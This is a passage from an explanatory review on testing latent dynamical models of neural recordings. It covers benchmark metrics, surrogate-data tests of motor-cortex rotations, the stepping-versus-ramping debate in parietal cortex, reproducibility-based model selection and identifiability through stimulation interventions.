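|---|---|---|---|
| Rate $R^2$ | Predicted and true firing rates | Underfitting | Yes |
| Co-smoothing | Predictions for neurons withheld from the model, against their average rates | Underfitting | No |
| State $R^2$ | Latent state, and the best affine prediction of it from the true state | Invented features | Yes |
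| Cycle consistency | Latent state, and its reconstruction from the predicted rates | Invented features | No |
| Input $R^2$ | True inputs, and the best affine prediction of them from the inferred inputs | Misattribution | Yes |

State $R^2$ measures how well the true state predicts the latent state. Researchers often do the opposite and predict the true state from the latent state, as Zang and colleagues did with their decoders. That score stays high however much extra activity a model contains, because the decoder can leave it out. State $R^2$ falls when a model contains extra activity, because the true state can't predict it.

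Cycle consistency tests for the same problem without access to the true system. It fits a linear map from the latent state to the logarithms of the predicted firing rates, discards the map's weakest components, and inverts it to reconstruct the latent state. Latent activity that doesn't affect the predicted rates can't be reconstructed. Models are most likely to invent this kind of activity, because training them to match the recordings doesn't penalize it.

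Versteeg and colleagues tried these measures on 30 models of the three-channel memory network, with between 3 and 64 latent variables. The smallest models underfitted. As the models grew, their latent states contained more activity that the true network did not have. In each case, the measure that works without the true system agreed closely with the one that needs it, which is encouraging for work on real recordings. Input $R^2$ has no such substitute, so misattribution is the hardest failure to detect in a brain.

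A model could do well on all of these measures and still have the wrong dynamics. The five-variable model of the feedforward chain probably would. It reproduced the recorded activity and received the true input, and its latent state should be close to a weighted sum of the true activity, since both are linearly related to the same recordings. The measures compare states, rates and inputs along the recorded path, but the false line attractor concerns how the model would behave away from that path. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, the 2026 version of the benchmark, mentions comparing whole flow fields as an alternative. It also provides tools for finding fixed points and for dynamical similarity analysis, though that analysis has its own weaknesses.

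### From simulated systems to real ones

Failures in simulations are more informative than successes. Qian and colleagues gave their models advantages that included the correct equation for single neurons and inputs that were either known or pure noise, and the models still produced attractors that did not exist. There is no reason to expect better results from a real recording, where neither advantage is available. A success applies only to the conditions of the simulation. The wiring diagram worked for a simulated fish in which every unit was observed, and Lueckmann and colleagues leave partial and noisy recordings to future work. Most neuroscientists can record only a small sample of neurons from a large circuit, which is the problem Qian and colleagues studied, and no one has shown that a wiring diagram solves it.

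The choice of simulation can also determine which method performs best. The *Toolkit* warns that assumptions about inputs, feedback and the number of latent variables can strongly affect which models recover the true dynamics. The 2025 benchmark dismissed the standard chaotic test systems as poor stand-ins for neural circuits. The newer version calls them a useful complement and adds a task with nearly chaotic dynamics and another based on oscillations. Nobody knows which of these test systems most resembles a given brain area, so a method that does well on one may not suit that area.

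Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by simulating rival explanations of their data, such as a line attractor and a chain, or neurons that ramp up gradually and neurons that step abruptly. Each simulation should match the experiment in number of recorded neurons, noise and length. If the method gives the same answer for both rivals, as the line attractor score did, that answer is not evidence for either. If it reliably distinguishes them, its result on the real data favours one over the other. The brain may still use a third mechanism that nobody simulated, which the method would probably assign to whichever rival it resembles more.

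## Testing with surrogate data and rival models

Researchers can also check a finding with artificial data made from the recording itself. Such *surrogate data* keep some simple features of the recording but lack the structure that the researchers believe they have found. They run the whole analysis on many surrogates and count how often the structure appears anyway. If $k$ of $B$ surrogates give a result at least as strong as the real data, the p-value is

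$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

When none of 1,000 surrogates matches the real result, $p$ is about 0.001.

The meaning of a small p-value depends on which features the surrogates keep. Suppose a clinician sees a monthly cycle in a patient's mood diary and compares the diary with copies in which the days are in random order. Shuffling the days removes any cycle, but it also removes the resemblance between each day's mood and the previous day's. A mood that drifts slowly without any cycle also has long waves, so comparing it with shuffled copies would easily give a small p-value. A test for a cycle needs surrogates that drift as slowly as the real diary but have no cycle.

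### Rotations in motor cortex

The choice of surrogates became important in a dispute about how the brain controls reaching. The firing rates of neurons in the motor cortex rise and fall several times during a reach, in patterns that follow no obvious feature of the movement. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues proposed that these patterns come from a dynamical system, in which preparation sets the starting state and the state then evolves by fixed rules. They recorded from four monkeys and analysed nine data sets, each with 27 to 108 kinds of reach.

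Their method, jPCA, looks for planes in which the activity rotates:

1. Average each neuron's firing rate over repetitions of the same reach. At each moment, subtract the neuron's average over all reaches.
2. Compress the population's activity to its six strongest components, $x$.
3. Fit the rule $\dot x = Mx$, requiring $M^\top = -M$.
4. Plot the activity in the plane where the fitted rule rotates fastest.

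The requirement in step 3 allows only rotation. Because $x^\top Mx$ equals its own negative, it must be zero, and so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert x\rVert^2 = 2x^\top\dot x = 2x^\top Mx = 0 .$$

The state therefore stays at a constant distance from the origin. Dividing the $R^2$ of the rotational fit by that of the best unrestricted matrix shows how much this restriction worsens the fit. A ratio near 1 means that rotation accounts for almost all of the dynamics that a linear rule can capture.

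Churchland and colleagues plotted the first 200 milliseconds of movement activity on a plane. The state rotated in the same direction for all reaches, even opposite ones. The plane contained 28% of the variance on average, a large part of the activity. They then simulated two rival populations with the same numbers of neurons and trials and the same noise as the recordings. One population responded to the hand's velocity, and the other to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither showed consistent rotations.

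Muscle activity did not rotate either, but Churchland and colleagues could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle by adding two rotations of fixed frequency, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This shows that rotations could drive muscles, but it is weak evidence that they do, because the researchers fitted the size and phase of both rotations, and a constant offset, separately for each reach.

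Since jPCA searches for rotation, it might find some in any complicated set of signals. Churchland and colleagues tested this by shuffling their data. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements in people with ALS* (Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues, 2015) repeated the tests on recordings from two patients who moved a cursor to eight targets. The most direct test inverted each electrode's movement activity for a random half of the targets, which kept every signal as complicated as before but broke the relationships between signals. The rotations disappeared, and over 300 shuffles the rotational fit was much worse than in the original data. So jPCA does not find strong rotations in every complicated set of signals.

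### Sequences that look like rotations

Not all motor neurons become active at the same time, and this alone can produce a rotating plot. Suppose each neuron has one symmetric burst of activity, $f(t-k)$, and the delays $k$ are spread evenly over a long interval. Take two weighted sums of the population, with weights $\cos\omega k$ and $\sin\omega k$. Away from the ends of the sequence,

$$\int f(t-k)\cos(\omega k)\,dk = F\cos\omega t, \qquad \int f(t-k)\sin(\omega k)\,dk = F\sin\omega t ,$$

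where $F$ depends on the shape of the burst. Plotted against each other, the sums trace a circle, although no neuron oscillates. Principal component analysis finds weights of this kind by itself. As Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, explain, the correlation between two neurons in such a sequence depends only on the gap between their delays, and the main components of such correlations are waves.

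Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, pointed out that the rival models of 2012 had no variation in delay, although earlier recordings showed plenty. They simulated 200 neurons that responded to velocity in reaches to 13 targets, with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds in their delays. The ratio of the rotational to the unrestricted fit was 0.79, compared with 0.77 in one of the original monkey recordings. So the velocity model had failed in 2012 because it lacked this variation, and jPCA alone could not exclude a velocity model that included it.

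Michaels and colleagues then designed a stricter test. They randomly reassigned each neuron's responses to different reaches, separately for each neuron, then kept swapping them until the covariances between neurons were 95% similar to the originals. They then ran jPCA. These surrogates keep each neuron's delay and its correlations with other neurons, but not the coordination of the responses across reaches. In the velocity model, the surrogates rotated about as strongly as the original ($p = 0.71$). They did not in the monkey recording ($p < 0.001$) or in a simulation of the oscillators proposed in 2012. Simple velocity tuning with delays therefore does not explain the monkey's rotations.

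The test can err in both directions. Michaels and colleagues note that a real oscillator would fail it if it started at the same phase for every reach. A model with delays and tuning to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk gave $p = 0.09$, which is not a wide margin for excluding all models of that type. The test also needed more than about 30 neurons and 8 kinds of reach to detect the rotations in the monkey recording. The recordings from patients had eight targets, just short of that.

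### What a failed shuffle can hide

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues argued in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (2019) that shuffled data can fail to rotate for an uninteresting reason. They reanalysed a recording from the 2012 study with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, and found that the neurons reached their peaks in roughly the same order in every reach. When they shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron, this order remained and the main components still traced curves, but jPCA returned noise.

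The cause was the subtraction in step 1 of jPCA. Shuffling made the population's response almost the same for every reach, so subtracting the average left little but noise. Lebedev and colleagues then delayed all activity by 100 milliseconds in half of the reaches, without changing the order of the neurons, and jPCA returned circles again. They also got circles from a simulation with no properties of motor cortex, in which each of 218 neurons responded one millisecond after the previous one, with a random strength for each reach. Circles appeared when some reaches began later than others, but never when all the neurons responded together.

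A consistent order of firing, with some variation in its starting time, is enough to make jPCA plot circles. A defender of the original analysis can fairly reply to the criticism of the shuffles that the subtraction is deliberate, because the claim is about how activity differs between reaches and the added delay creates such a difference. That reply does not refute the result about firing order.

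The order of firing needs a control as well. Sorting neurons by peak time produces a diagonal band even from random signals, so the order has to reappear in data that were not used for the sorting. Lebedev and colleagues came close to such a check. They sorted neurons by their average activity over all reaches and found that the order persisted, with some jitter, in single reaches.

### Surrogates with the same correlations

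*Structure in neural population recordings* (Elsayed and Cunningham, 2017) describes a more general way to make surrogates. Each recording is a tensor, a block of numbers indexed here by time, neuron and reach. The surrogates match the recording's averages and its covariances along each dimension, and are otherwise as random as possible. The method is called tensor maximum entropy because entropy measures randomness.

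After subtracting the averages, one can write the block as a sum of patterns. Each is the product of a pattern $i$ over time, a pattern $j$ over neurons and a pattern $k$ over reaches. The surrogate gives each product a random Gaussian weight with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2_{ijk} = \frac{1}{a_i + b_j + c_k},$$

where the method chooses the numbers $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_k$ so that the three sets of covariances match those of the recording on average. The surrogates are then as smooth over time as the real activity, with the same correlations between neurons and the same similarities between reaches. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech in people with* paralysis applied the method to speech, to test whether rotations there were surprising given the smoothness of the data.

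Elsayed and Cunningham found stronger dynamical structure in motor cortex than in their surrogates. Smoothness and correlations still contribute a good deal to such fits. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, applied the same method to one simulated network. The rotational fit had an $R^2$ of 0.55 and the surrogates had a median of 0.27, so comparing 0.55 with zero would overstate the finding.

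These surrogates do not settle the objection about sequences. They match the correlations over time and the correlations between neurons separately, so they lose the information about which neuron is active when. A sequence consists of that information, so it can score higher than the surrogates even if no oscillator produces it.

| Test | What the surrogates keep | What the test can exclude as an explanation |
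|---|---|---|
| Turning half the responses upside down | Complexity of each signal | jPCA finds rotations in any complicated signals |
| Reassigning reaches, with matched covariances | Each neuron's responses and delay, correlations between neurons | Fixed delays with simple tuning |
| Tensor maximum entropy | Averages, and covariances over time, neurons and reaches | Smoothness and correlations |

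A statistically significant result can still be weak. Kalidindi and colleagues trained a network to follow a target at constant speed, and its activity hardly rotated, with an $R^2$ of 0.13. The rotation was still significant under the tensor maximum entropy test because the surrogates rotated even less.

### What produces the rotations

None of these tests addresses what causes the rotations. Many researchers took the rotations as a sign that connections within motor cortex generate the movement pattern without outside input. Kalidindi and colleagues tested whether the rotations require those connections. They trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received information about the joints and muscles after a delay of 50 milliseconds. One task was to return the arm to its position after a push, and the other was to reach for a target.

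Kalidindi and colleagues then trained new networks without recurrent connections, which link units within the same layer. Such a network has no dynamics of its own, so its activity changes only when its inputs change. The team also analysed recordings from monkeys. The table gives the $R^2$ of the purely rotational fit, and every value was significantly higher than that of the surrogates.

| System | Arm pushed | Reaching |
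|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.41 | |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Activity in the networks without recurrent connections rotated because their inputs did. A joint's angle and angular velocity are out of phase, as in a pendulum, so the state of the arm moves in loops. When something pushed the arm, activity in the somatosensory cortex, which receives sensations from the body, rotated as clearly as activity in the motor cortex. Rotations are therefore not specific to areas that generate movement.

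Among the networks, the unrestricted linear fit was better on the original data than on the surrogates only when the network had recurrent connections. It was also better on the original data from the monkeys' motor and somatosensory cortex. This difference may be a better sign of recurrent dynamics than rotation is, but the comparison rests on few trained networks.

Churchland and colleagues pointed out that about 150 milliseconds of the activity in the original recordings comes before the hand has moved, so sensory feedback from the movement cannot be the source of the early rotation. Signals from other parts of the brain still could be, and the researchers left open whether the dynamics arise locally or in loops through other regions.

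Kuzmina and colleagues prefer to describe the rotations as travelling waves, in which activity passes through the population in a fixed order. They fitted a simple wave model to 59 recordings from five sets of experiments, and it described all of them well, including some that had shown no common rotation. They concluded that a wave is sufficient, but not necessary, for the state to rotate in a single kind of reach. Whether all reaches rotate together depends mostly on how much the activity varies between reaches compared with within each reach.

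The wave is another description of the same activity, so it does not compete with the dynamical system as a cause. Either a ring of connected neurons or inputs that arrive one after another could produce a wave. The feedforward chain that looked like a line attractor should also give a rotating plot, although none of its eigenvalues corresponds to a cycle.

### Steps or ramps in a single decision

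Surrogates can show that a simple explanation is insufficient, but they don't identify the right one. To look for it, researchers compare rival models on the same data. The result depends on which models they include, as a long dispute about the parietal cortex illustrates.

In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their main direction with an eye movement. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually increase their average firing rate before the response. The usual explanation is drift-diffusion, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound and the decision ends. The total drifts towards the correct answer while fluctuating at random.

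But an average can ramp when no single trial does. If a neuron jumps from 20 to 60 spikes per second at a random moment within one second, each moment being equally likely, the average over trials rises in a straight line. Even the variability between trials can be the same. Let a signal start at zero and jump to $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability, at a random time $T$ between 0 and 1. For two times $s < t$,

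$$E[x_s x_t] = P(T \le s) = s .$$

Pure diffusion has the same covariance as the stepping signal. In both cases the variance grows steadily, and the correlation between times $s$ and $t$, with $s < t$, is $\sqrt{s/t}$. Averages, variances and correlations therefore can't distinguish the two. Only the full distribution can, because halfway through the trial the stepping signal is at $-1$, 0 or $+1$, while the diffusing signal can take any value.

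In 2015 Kenneth Latimer, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues fitted two models to the spikes of single LIP neurons. In one, a hidden firing rate diffused to a bound, and in the other, the stepping model, it jumped once. The stepping model fitted better for about three-quarters of the neurons that distinguished the choices. Michael Shadlen and colleagues objected that this conclusion relied on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys accumulated evidence, and that stepping explained other existing data less well.

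Such a comparison always selects one of the two models, even when neither is right. In 2018 Chandramouli Chandrasekaran and colleagues simulated neurons whose mechanism they knew, but which differed from both models in minor ways, such as the distribution of spikes. The comparison could then favour the wrong mechanism.

In 2019, David Zoltowski, Latimer, Pillow and colleagues made the spiking more realistic in both the stepping and ramping models, and stepping was still the better fit for more neurons. They then gave the ramping model a baseline firing rate above zero and let its output flatten at high rates. This version described about as many neurons as the stepping model did, but for many of those neurons the fitted ramp fluctuated so strongly that it was hard to distinguish from a step. The apparent majority of stepping neurons in 2015 therefore depended partly on a ramping model that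 was too rigid.

Other data have been just as ambiguous. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* compared step and ramp models of dopamine signals in animals that chose when to move. The step model fitted better in about half of the trials, and the ramp model in the other half. The study favours ramps based on other analyses.

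A single neuron emits too few spikes to reveal its rate at every moment of a trial. Recording many neurons with the same role together would solve this problem, but LIP neurons that respond to the same place in the visual field are scattered, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains, so older electrodes could rarely do this. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used new probes to record large populations of LIP neurons at once. They found that a weighted sum of the neurons' activity drifted and diffused on individual trials and helped predict both the choice and its timing. Talluri and Nienborg (2024) read this as further evidence for drift-diffusion in their commentary, *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*.

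Steinemann's result is strong evidence about the population's shared signal, but it does not show that each neuron ramps. If neurons step at different moments within the same trial, their sum rises gradually. The simulated circuit in *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* addresses this possibility. Latimer's result about single neurons and Steinemann's about the sum over many neurons can therefore both be true.

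In 2025 Thomas Luo, Carlos Brody and colleagues trained a flexible network to learn the flow field of neural activity, rather than choosing between two fixed mechanisms. They used recordings of hundreds of neurons in rats that judged which side had played more clicks. Incoming evidence had the most influence on the activity early in a decision, and the population's own dynamics had the most influence later. Luo and colleagues interpret this change as the moment of commitment, and its timing varied widely between trials. A simplified model with this transition reproduced both ramping and stepping neurons, a combination that neither of the original models allowed. However, the recordings came mainly from frontal cortex and striatum in rats listening to sounds, so we can't conclude from them what LIP neurons do in monkeys.

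The task also affects how neurons represent a decision. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to signal first that they had decided, by looking at a neutral target, and only later what they had decided. LIP then represented the decision in distinct but coordinated ways. A single sum that represents the whole decision may therefore result partly from experiments in which one eye movement reports both.

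### Why held-out prediction keeps false features

If two rigid models are too few, a researcher can fit one flexible model that includes both mechanisms. In 2020 Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel studied whether one can trust the mechanism that such a fit finds. Their model has a single latent variable that moves on a landscape $\Phi$ under random shocks:

$$\dot x = -D\,\Phi'(x) + \sqrt{2D}\,\xi(t) .$$

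$D$ sets the strength of the noise $\xi$. The neuron fires at a rate that depends on $x$. The state tends to move downhill on the landscape, so a steady slope produces a noisy ramp, while two valleys separated by a ridge produce sudden jumps. The fitting program starts with a simple landscape and adds detail as it improves the fit.

The usual way to stop fitting in time is to choose the version that best predicts held-out data. Genkin and Engel found that many versions predicted held-out data about equally well, although their landscapes differed. The version with the best score often had valleys that did not exist in the simulated system.

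A simple calculation shows why more data need not help. Suppose a model has one unnecessary parameter, whose true value is zero. We estimate it from half of a long recording and test it on the other half. Let $a$ be the estimate from the first half and $b$ the one that the second half would have given, both in units of their standard error. Relative to a model without the parameter, the log-likelihood of the second half changes by

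$$ab - \tfrac12 a^2 .$$

This is positive, and held-out prediction therefore keeps the false parameter, whenever $b/a$ is greater than $\tfrac12$. For two independent Gaussian errors, that happens about 35% of the time, however long the recording is.

With a lot of data, the parameter is tiny and hardly affects the predictions. It can still change the interpretation, because a slight dent in a nearly flat part of the landscape creates a new valley, which a reader would report as another resting state of the brain.

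### Keeping what two halves agree on

Genkin and Engel's alternative is to look for features that recur in separate samples:

1. Divide the data into two halves.
2. Fit the flexible model to each half, and save the landscape after every step of the fitting.
3. Calculate the complexity of each saved landscape, which measures how much structure it imposes on the paths of the latent state.
4. Pair landscapes of similar complexity from the two halves, and measure how much they differ.
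5. Select the most complex pair whose difference is still below a chosen threshold.

At low complexity, the landscapes fitted to the two halves of the data are nearly the same, because both contain the real features. As fitting continues, each landscape also gains features from the noise in its own half. These usually appear in different places, so the difference between the landscapes grows. In simulations, this procedure found the correct landscape where held-out prediction did not. Genkin and Engel also applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys.

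The method fits each model to only half of the data, and a strict threshold discards real but weak features. With several latent variables, the two fits may also express the same dynamics in different axes, so one has to align the models before comparing them or compare properties that don't depend on the axes.

Comparing the two halves of the data can detect only errors that vary by chance. If unrecorded neurons make a chain look like a line attractor, they do so in both halves. A model with one latent variable, fitted to a system that needs two, also makes the same error in both. The procedure can show that a feature is reproducible, but a researcher still needs to simulate rival mechanisms to find out whether they would produce it too.

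### Using the deviations from the average

Even a perfectly measured average can be compatible with opposite mechanisms, because unknown inputs can make up for differences in the dynamics. Suppose the average decision signal rises by 1 at each step, so that $\bar x_t = t$, and the rule is $x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + u_t + \varepsilon_t$. The input that produces this average is

$$u_t = \bar x_{t+1} - \lambda\bar x_t = 1 + (1-\lambda)\,t .$$

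Three circuits with different values of $\lambda$ and different inputs give the same average trajectory. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the circuit is leaky, and the input has to grow over time. With $\lambda = 1$ it is an integrator with constant input. With $\lambda = 1.1$ it amplifies any departure from its starting point, and the input has to fall over time.

In 2023 Aniruddh Galgali, Maneesh Sahani and Valerio Mante showed how to separate such mechanisms by means of the differences between trials. Let $r_t = x_t - \bar x_t$ be a trial's deviation from the average. If the input is the same on every trial, it cancels:

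$$r_{t+1} = \lambda r_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

After ten steps, a deviation of 1 grows to 2.6 in the runaway circuit, stays at 1 in the integrator and shrinks to 0.35 in the leaky circuit. In a nonlinear system with many variables, a matrix that can change over time and between conditions replaces $\lambda$. This is also why dynamical similarity analysis could separate the three decision circuits even though their averages were indistinguishable.

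Measurement noise complicates the estimate. If it has as much variance as the true deviations, a simple regression of each measured deviation on the previous one halves the result, so that 0.9 looks like 0.45. Galgali and colleagues avoided this with *instrumental variables*, which here means using still earlier measurements. If $y_t$ is the measured deviation and its noise is independent from step to step, then

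$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_{t+1},\,y_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(y_t,\,y_{t-1})} = \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_{t-1})}{\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_{t-1})} = \lambda .$$

The noise has dropped out, because measurements at different times do not share it.

Galgali and colleagues applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys making decisions about moving dots. The deviations always died away, though at a rate that changed during the trial. This counts against a runaway process within the recorded area. When the monkeys moved their eyes, the average activity rotated strongly, but the deviations did not follow the same rotation. They concluded that the rotation in this area probably comes from inputs. The same may not be true of the motor cortex during reaching, but the same comparison is possible there, and it would give more direct evidence about the cause of the rotations than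 the surrogate tests do.

The cancellation works only if the input is the same on every trial. If attention varies from trial to trial, the resulting difference in input lasts for the whole trial and makes the circuit look more persistent than it is. Unrecorded neurons can also create false persistence, as they did in the regressions on the feedforward chain. Stimulating chosen neurons would avoid part of the problem, because the experimenter would know when each deviation began and what caused it.

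## Testing by intervening on the system

An *intervention* is a change that an experimenter imposes on a system, such as a pulse of light or current that drives chosen neurons. It can help with both kinds of non-identifiability. An intervention that acts on only one latent variable identifies that variable's axis, so a model with rotated axes no longer fits. It can also move the system into states that it rarely reaches on its own, where models that give the same predictions for ordinary recordings give different ones.

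### How an override marks an axis

In the symptom diary example, one model uses low mood $m$ and anxiety $a$, and the equivalent model uses the rotated variables $p = (m-a)/\sqrt2$ and $q = (m+a)/\sqrt2$.

Suppose a sedative sets tomorrow's anxiety to a level $u$, whatever it is today, and has no direct effect on mood. This is a *hard intervention*, because it replaces the variable's usual rule. Apart from the shocks, tomorrow's values are $m_{t+1} = 0.9m_t$ and $a_{t+1} = u$. In the rotated axes they become

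$$p_{t+1} = 0.45\,(p_t+q_t) - 0.71u, \qquad q_{t+1} = 0.45\,(p_t+q_t) + 0.71u .$$

Both rotated variables respond to the drug, but both still depend on their past. If the modeller requires a drug either to override a variable completely or to leave it alone, the rotated model cannot describe these data.

A drug that only added $u$ to anxiety would not have this effect unless the modeller assumed in advance that the drug acts on few variables. Otherwise, a change in the input matrix can compensate for any rotation, as in Kalman's systems.

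### From an affine map to single axes

Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, built hard interventions into the transition equation:

$$x_{t+1} = D_t\,g(x_t) + Bu_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $u_t$ records which stimulation channels are active and $B$ gives their effects on the latent variables. $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each latent variable the stimulation reaches and a 1 for each of the rest. The experimenter knows $u_t$, but the model has to learn $B$, because nobody knows in advance which latent variables an electrode affects.

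Their theorem covers linear dynamics and piecewise-linear readouts. Tolle and colleagues extended it to smooth nonlinear dynamics and smooth, invertible readouts. Their proof starts from the result that constant Gaussian noise leaves only an affine ambiguity, $\hat x = Mx + c$. Stimulation doesn't change the readout, so the same $M$ and $c$ apply with and without it.

The next step compares the average next state in the two models. Hats mark the second model, and any constant offset is part of $g$. Without stimulation,

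$$\hat g(Mx+c) = Mg(x) + c ,$$

and with stimulation,

$$\hat D\,\hat g(Mx+c) + \hat Bu = M\big(Dg(x) + Bu\big) + c .$$

Differentiating both equations with respect to $x$ removes the constants and the inputs. With $J$ and $\hat J$ for the Jacobians of $g$ and $\hat g$, the results are $\hat JM = MJ$ and $\hat D\hat JM = MDJ$. Substituting the first into the second gives $\hat DMJ = MDJ$. At any point where $J$ is invertible it cancels, which leaves

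$$\hat DM = MD .$$

This equation forces $M_{ij}$ to be zero whenever the stimulation reaches either variable $i$ of the second model or variable $j$ of the first, but not both. Variables can therefore mix within the stimulated and unstimulated groups but not between them, a property theorists call block identifiability.

With two latent variables and an intervention on the second, $D$ has the diagonal $(1, 0)$. If $\hat D$ is the same, then

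$$\hat DM = \begin{pmatrix}M_{11}&M_{12}\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad MD = \begin{pmatrix}M_{11}&0\\M_{21}&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so $M_{12}$ and $M_{21}$ are both zero. The only other possibility is that $\hat D$ has the diagonal $(0, 1)$, in which case the two models list the variables in opposite order. One hard intervention has removed every rotation except those that swap or flip the axes.

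With more variables, the blocks shrink to single variables if, for every pair of latent variables, some intervention reaches exactly one of them. This is called the *unordered pairs condition*. Suppose one electrode reaches the first and second of four variables, and another reaches the first and third. The first electrode separates variables 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the second splits both blocks. Only the variables' order, scales and zero points remain undetermined. In principle, $k$ electrodes can separate up to $2^k$ variables, so five could be enough for 25. But experimenters can't choose which latent variables an electrode reaches, so they have to add electrodes and hope that they reach different combinations.

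The theorem also assumes that the latent state can take any value in every condition, with or without stimulation, and it needs recordings that follow the system over time. *Towards Identifiability of Interventional Stochastic Differential Equations* (Zweig, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the data are only samples from the distribution the system settles into under each intervention. For linear systems, it gives tight bounds on the number of interventions needed.

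### Simulations with a known answer

Nejatbakhsh and Wang's simulations included two circuits for short-term memory, one low-rank and the other functionally feedforward. The second is related to the chain that wrongly appeared as a line attractor in Qian and colleagues' fitted models. When trained on data with stimulation, the interventional model recovered the latent variables and the connections. The fitted model was linear, so this result doesn't show what would happen with the wrong model class.

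Tolle and colleagues tested the nonlinear version on the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simplified description of a firing neuron with a fast voltage-like variable and a slow recovery variable. The two variables repeat the same cycle, which a linear model can't sustain at a fixed size. They trained on 200 simulated 50-second recordings, each with four measured signals and pulses at random times. On new recordings with somewhat stronger pulses, rollouts of the nonlinear model matched the true latent states with a correlation of 0.97. A linear interventional model spiraled into a resting state instead of repeating the cycle. On a second oscillator, the Van der Pol equations, the correlations were 0.93 for the nonlinear model and 0.55 for the linear one.

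Tolle and colleagues set small entries of $B$ to zero as training went on. Without this step, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.74, probably because every pulse then seemed to reach every latent variable slightly, so no intervention could separate any pair of them.

Their simulated decision circuits show the other benefit of interventions, which is that they reach new states. In the circuit with two resting states, the first latent variable follows

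$$\dot x_1 = -0.6x_1^3 + 2x_1 + 0.1 .$$

The system has resting states near −1.80 and 1.85, with a ridge near −0.05 between them. The random shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, so once the state has settled, it almost never crosses the ridge unaided. Pulses with strengths between −3 and 3 carry it across. Tolle and colleagues varied the number of pulses in the training data from zero to about 600, and the accuracy of the latent states rose from near chance to near its maximum.

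For the same number of pulses, varying their strength also improved the latent states by 1.86 standard deviations, and irregular timing improved them by 0.71. Pulses of constant strength at regular intervals gave the worst results. The theorem explains why variety helps. Its guarantee covers the dynamics only in regions the training data reach, and identical pulses keep sending the system to the same few regions.

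Rollout accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the latent states, while reconstruction scores stayed high even when the states were wrong. This is probably because the model processes a whole recording before reconstructing it, so errors in the learned dynamics have little effect on the reconstruction. A rollout, however, depends on the transition function at every step.

Tolle and colleagues also tested partial overrides by varying the stimulation from pure addition to a complete override of the variable. The interventional model did poorly with pure addition and improved gradually, reaching a correlation of 0.98 with a complete override. They compared it with two models that do not assume an override. One adds the input to the latent state, which is the correct rule for purely additive stimulation. Even with that stimulation, it did not recover the latent states nearly as well as the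 interventional model did with a complete override. The theory predicts this because additive stimulation does not rule out rotations of the latent states.

### A monkey and a patient

Tolle and colleagues then fitted linear and nonlinear interventional models to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of one macaque. The data covered 1,371 trials over 14 sessions, recorded with 96 electrodes. Half the trials included electrical stimulation, across 12 sites. The nonlinear model reconstructed trials better than the linear one, both with and without stimulation. In rollouts it did better only with stimulation, so the choice of model mattered most when the circuit was pushed away from its usual activity.

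The second data set came from one epilepsy patient with electrodes inside the brain. It included 99 recording channels, 50 stimulation sites and 423 single-pulse trials. Tolle and colleagues withheld all ten trials from one site in the right hippocampus. To predict the response to stimulation at that site, they trained a small network to calculate a site's effect on the latent variables from its position in the brain. The model received about 47 milliseconds of activity from before the pulse and predicted the 200 milliseconds after it. The nonlinear model's rollouts correlated with the recorded response at 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model.

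This is a good prediction for a site whose stimulation was not in the training data, but the nearest training site was only 3.5 millimetres away. The published comparison is between the two models. A stricter test would also include the simplest alternative, reusing the average response to stimulation at the neighbouring site. The theorem gives no guarantee for sites outside the training data, and Tolle and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

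Tolle and colleagues also used the model for virtual experiments on 77 pairs of electrode contacts, 33 of which nobody had stimulated. Simulated pulses produced larger and longer responses in tissue that doctors had marked as epileptic than in healthy tissue. The difference in size was 1.08 standard deviations. Doctors would value a map of these responses for locating the source of seizures, but the researchers treat this one as a pilot. It comes from a single patient, and many of the virtual sites are far from any real stimulation.

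Neither data set shows that the latent axes are correct. Judging by the fitted $B$, the stimulation channels separated about 93% of the pairs of latent variables in the monkey but only 44% in the patient. Even if every other assumption held, more than half of the patient's pairs could still be mixed. Because these percentages come from the fitted model, they can't confirm that stimulation separates the pairs in the brain. It is also unclear how completely a pulse of current overrides a latent variable. Tolle and colleagues suggest that silencing neurons with light, or controlling a cell's currents with a dynamic clamp, may come closer to a complete override.

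### The hypothalamic line attractor

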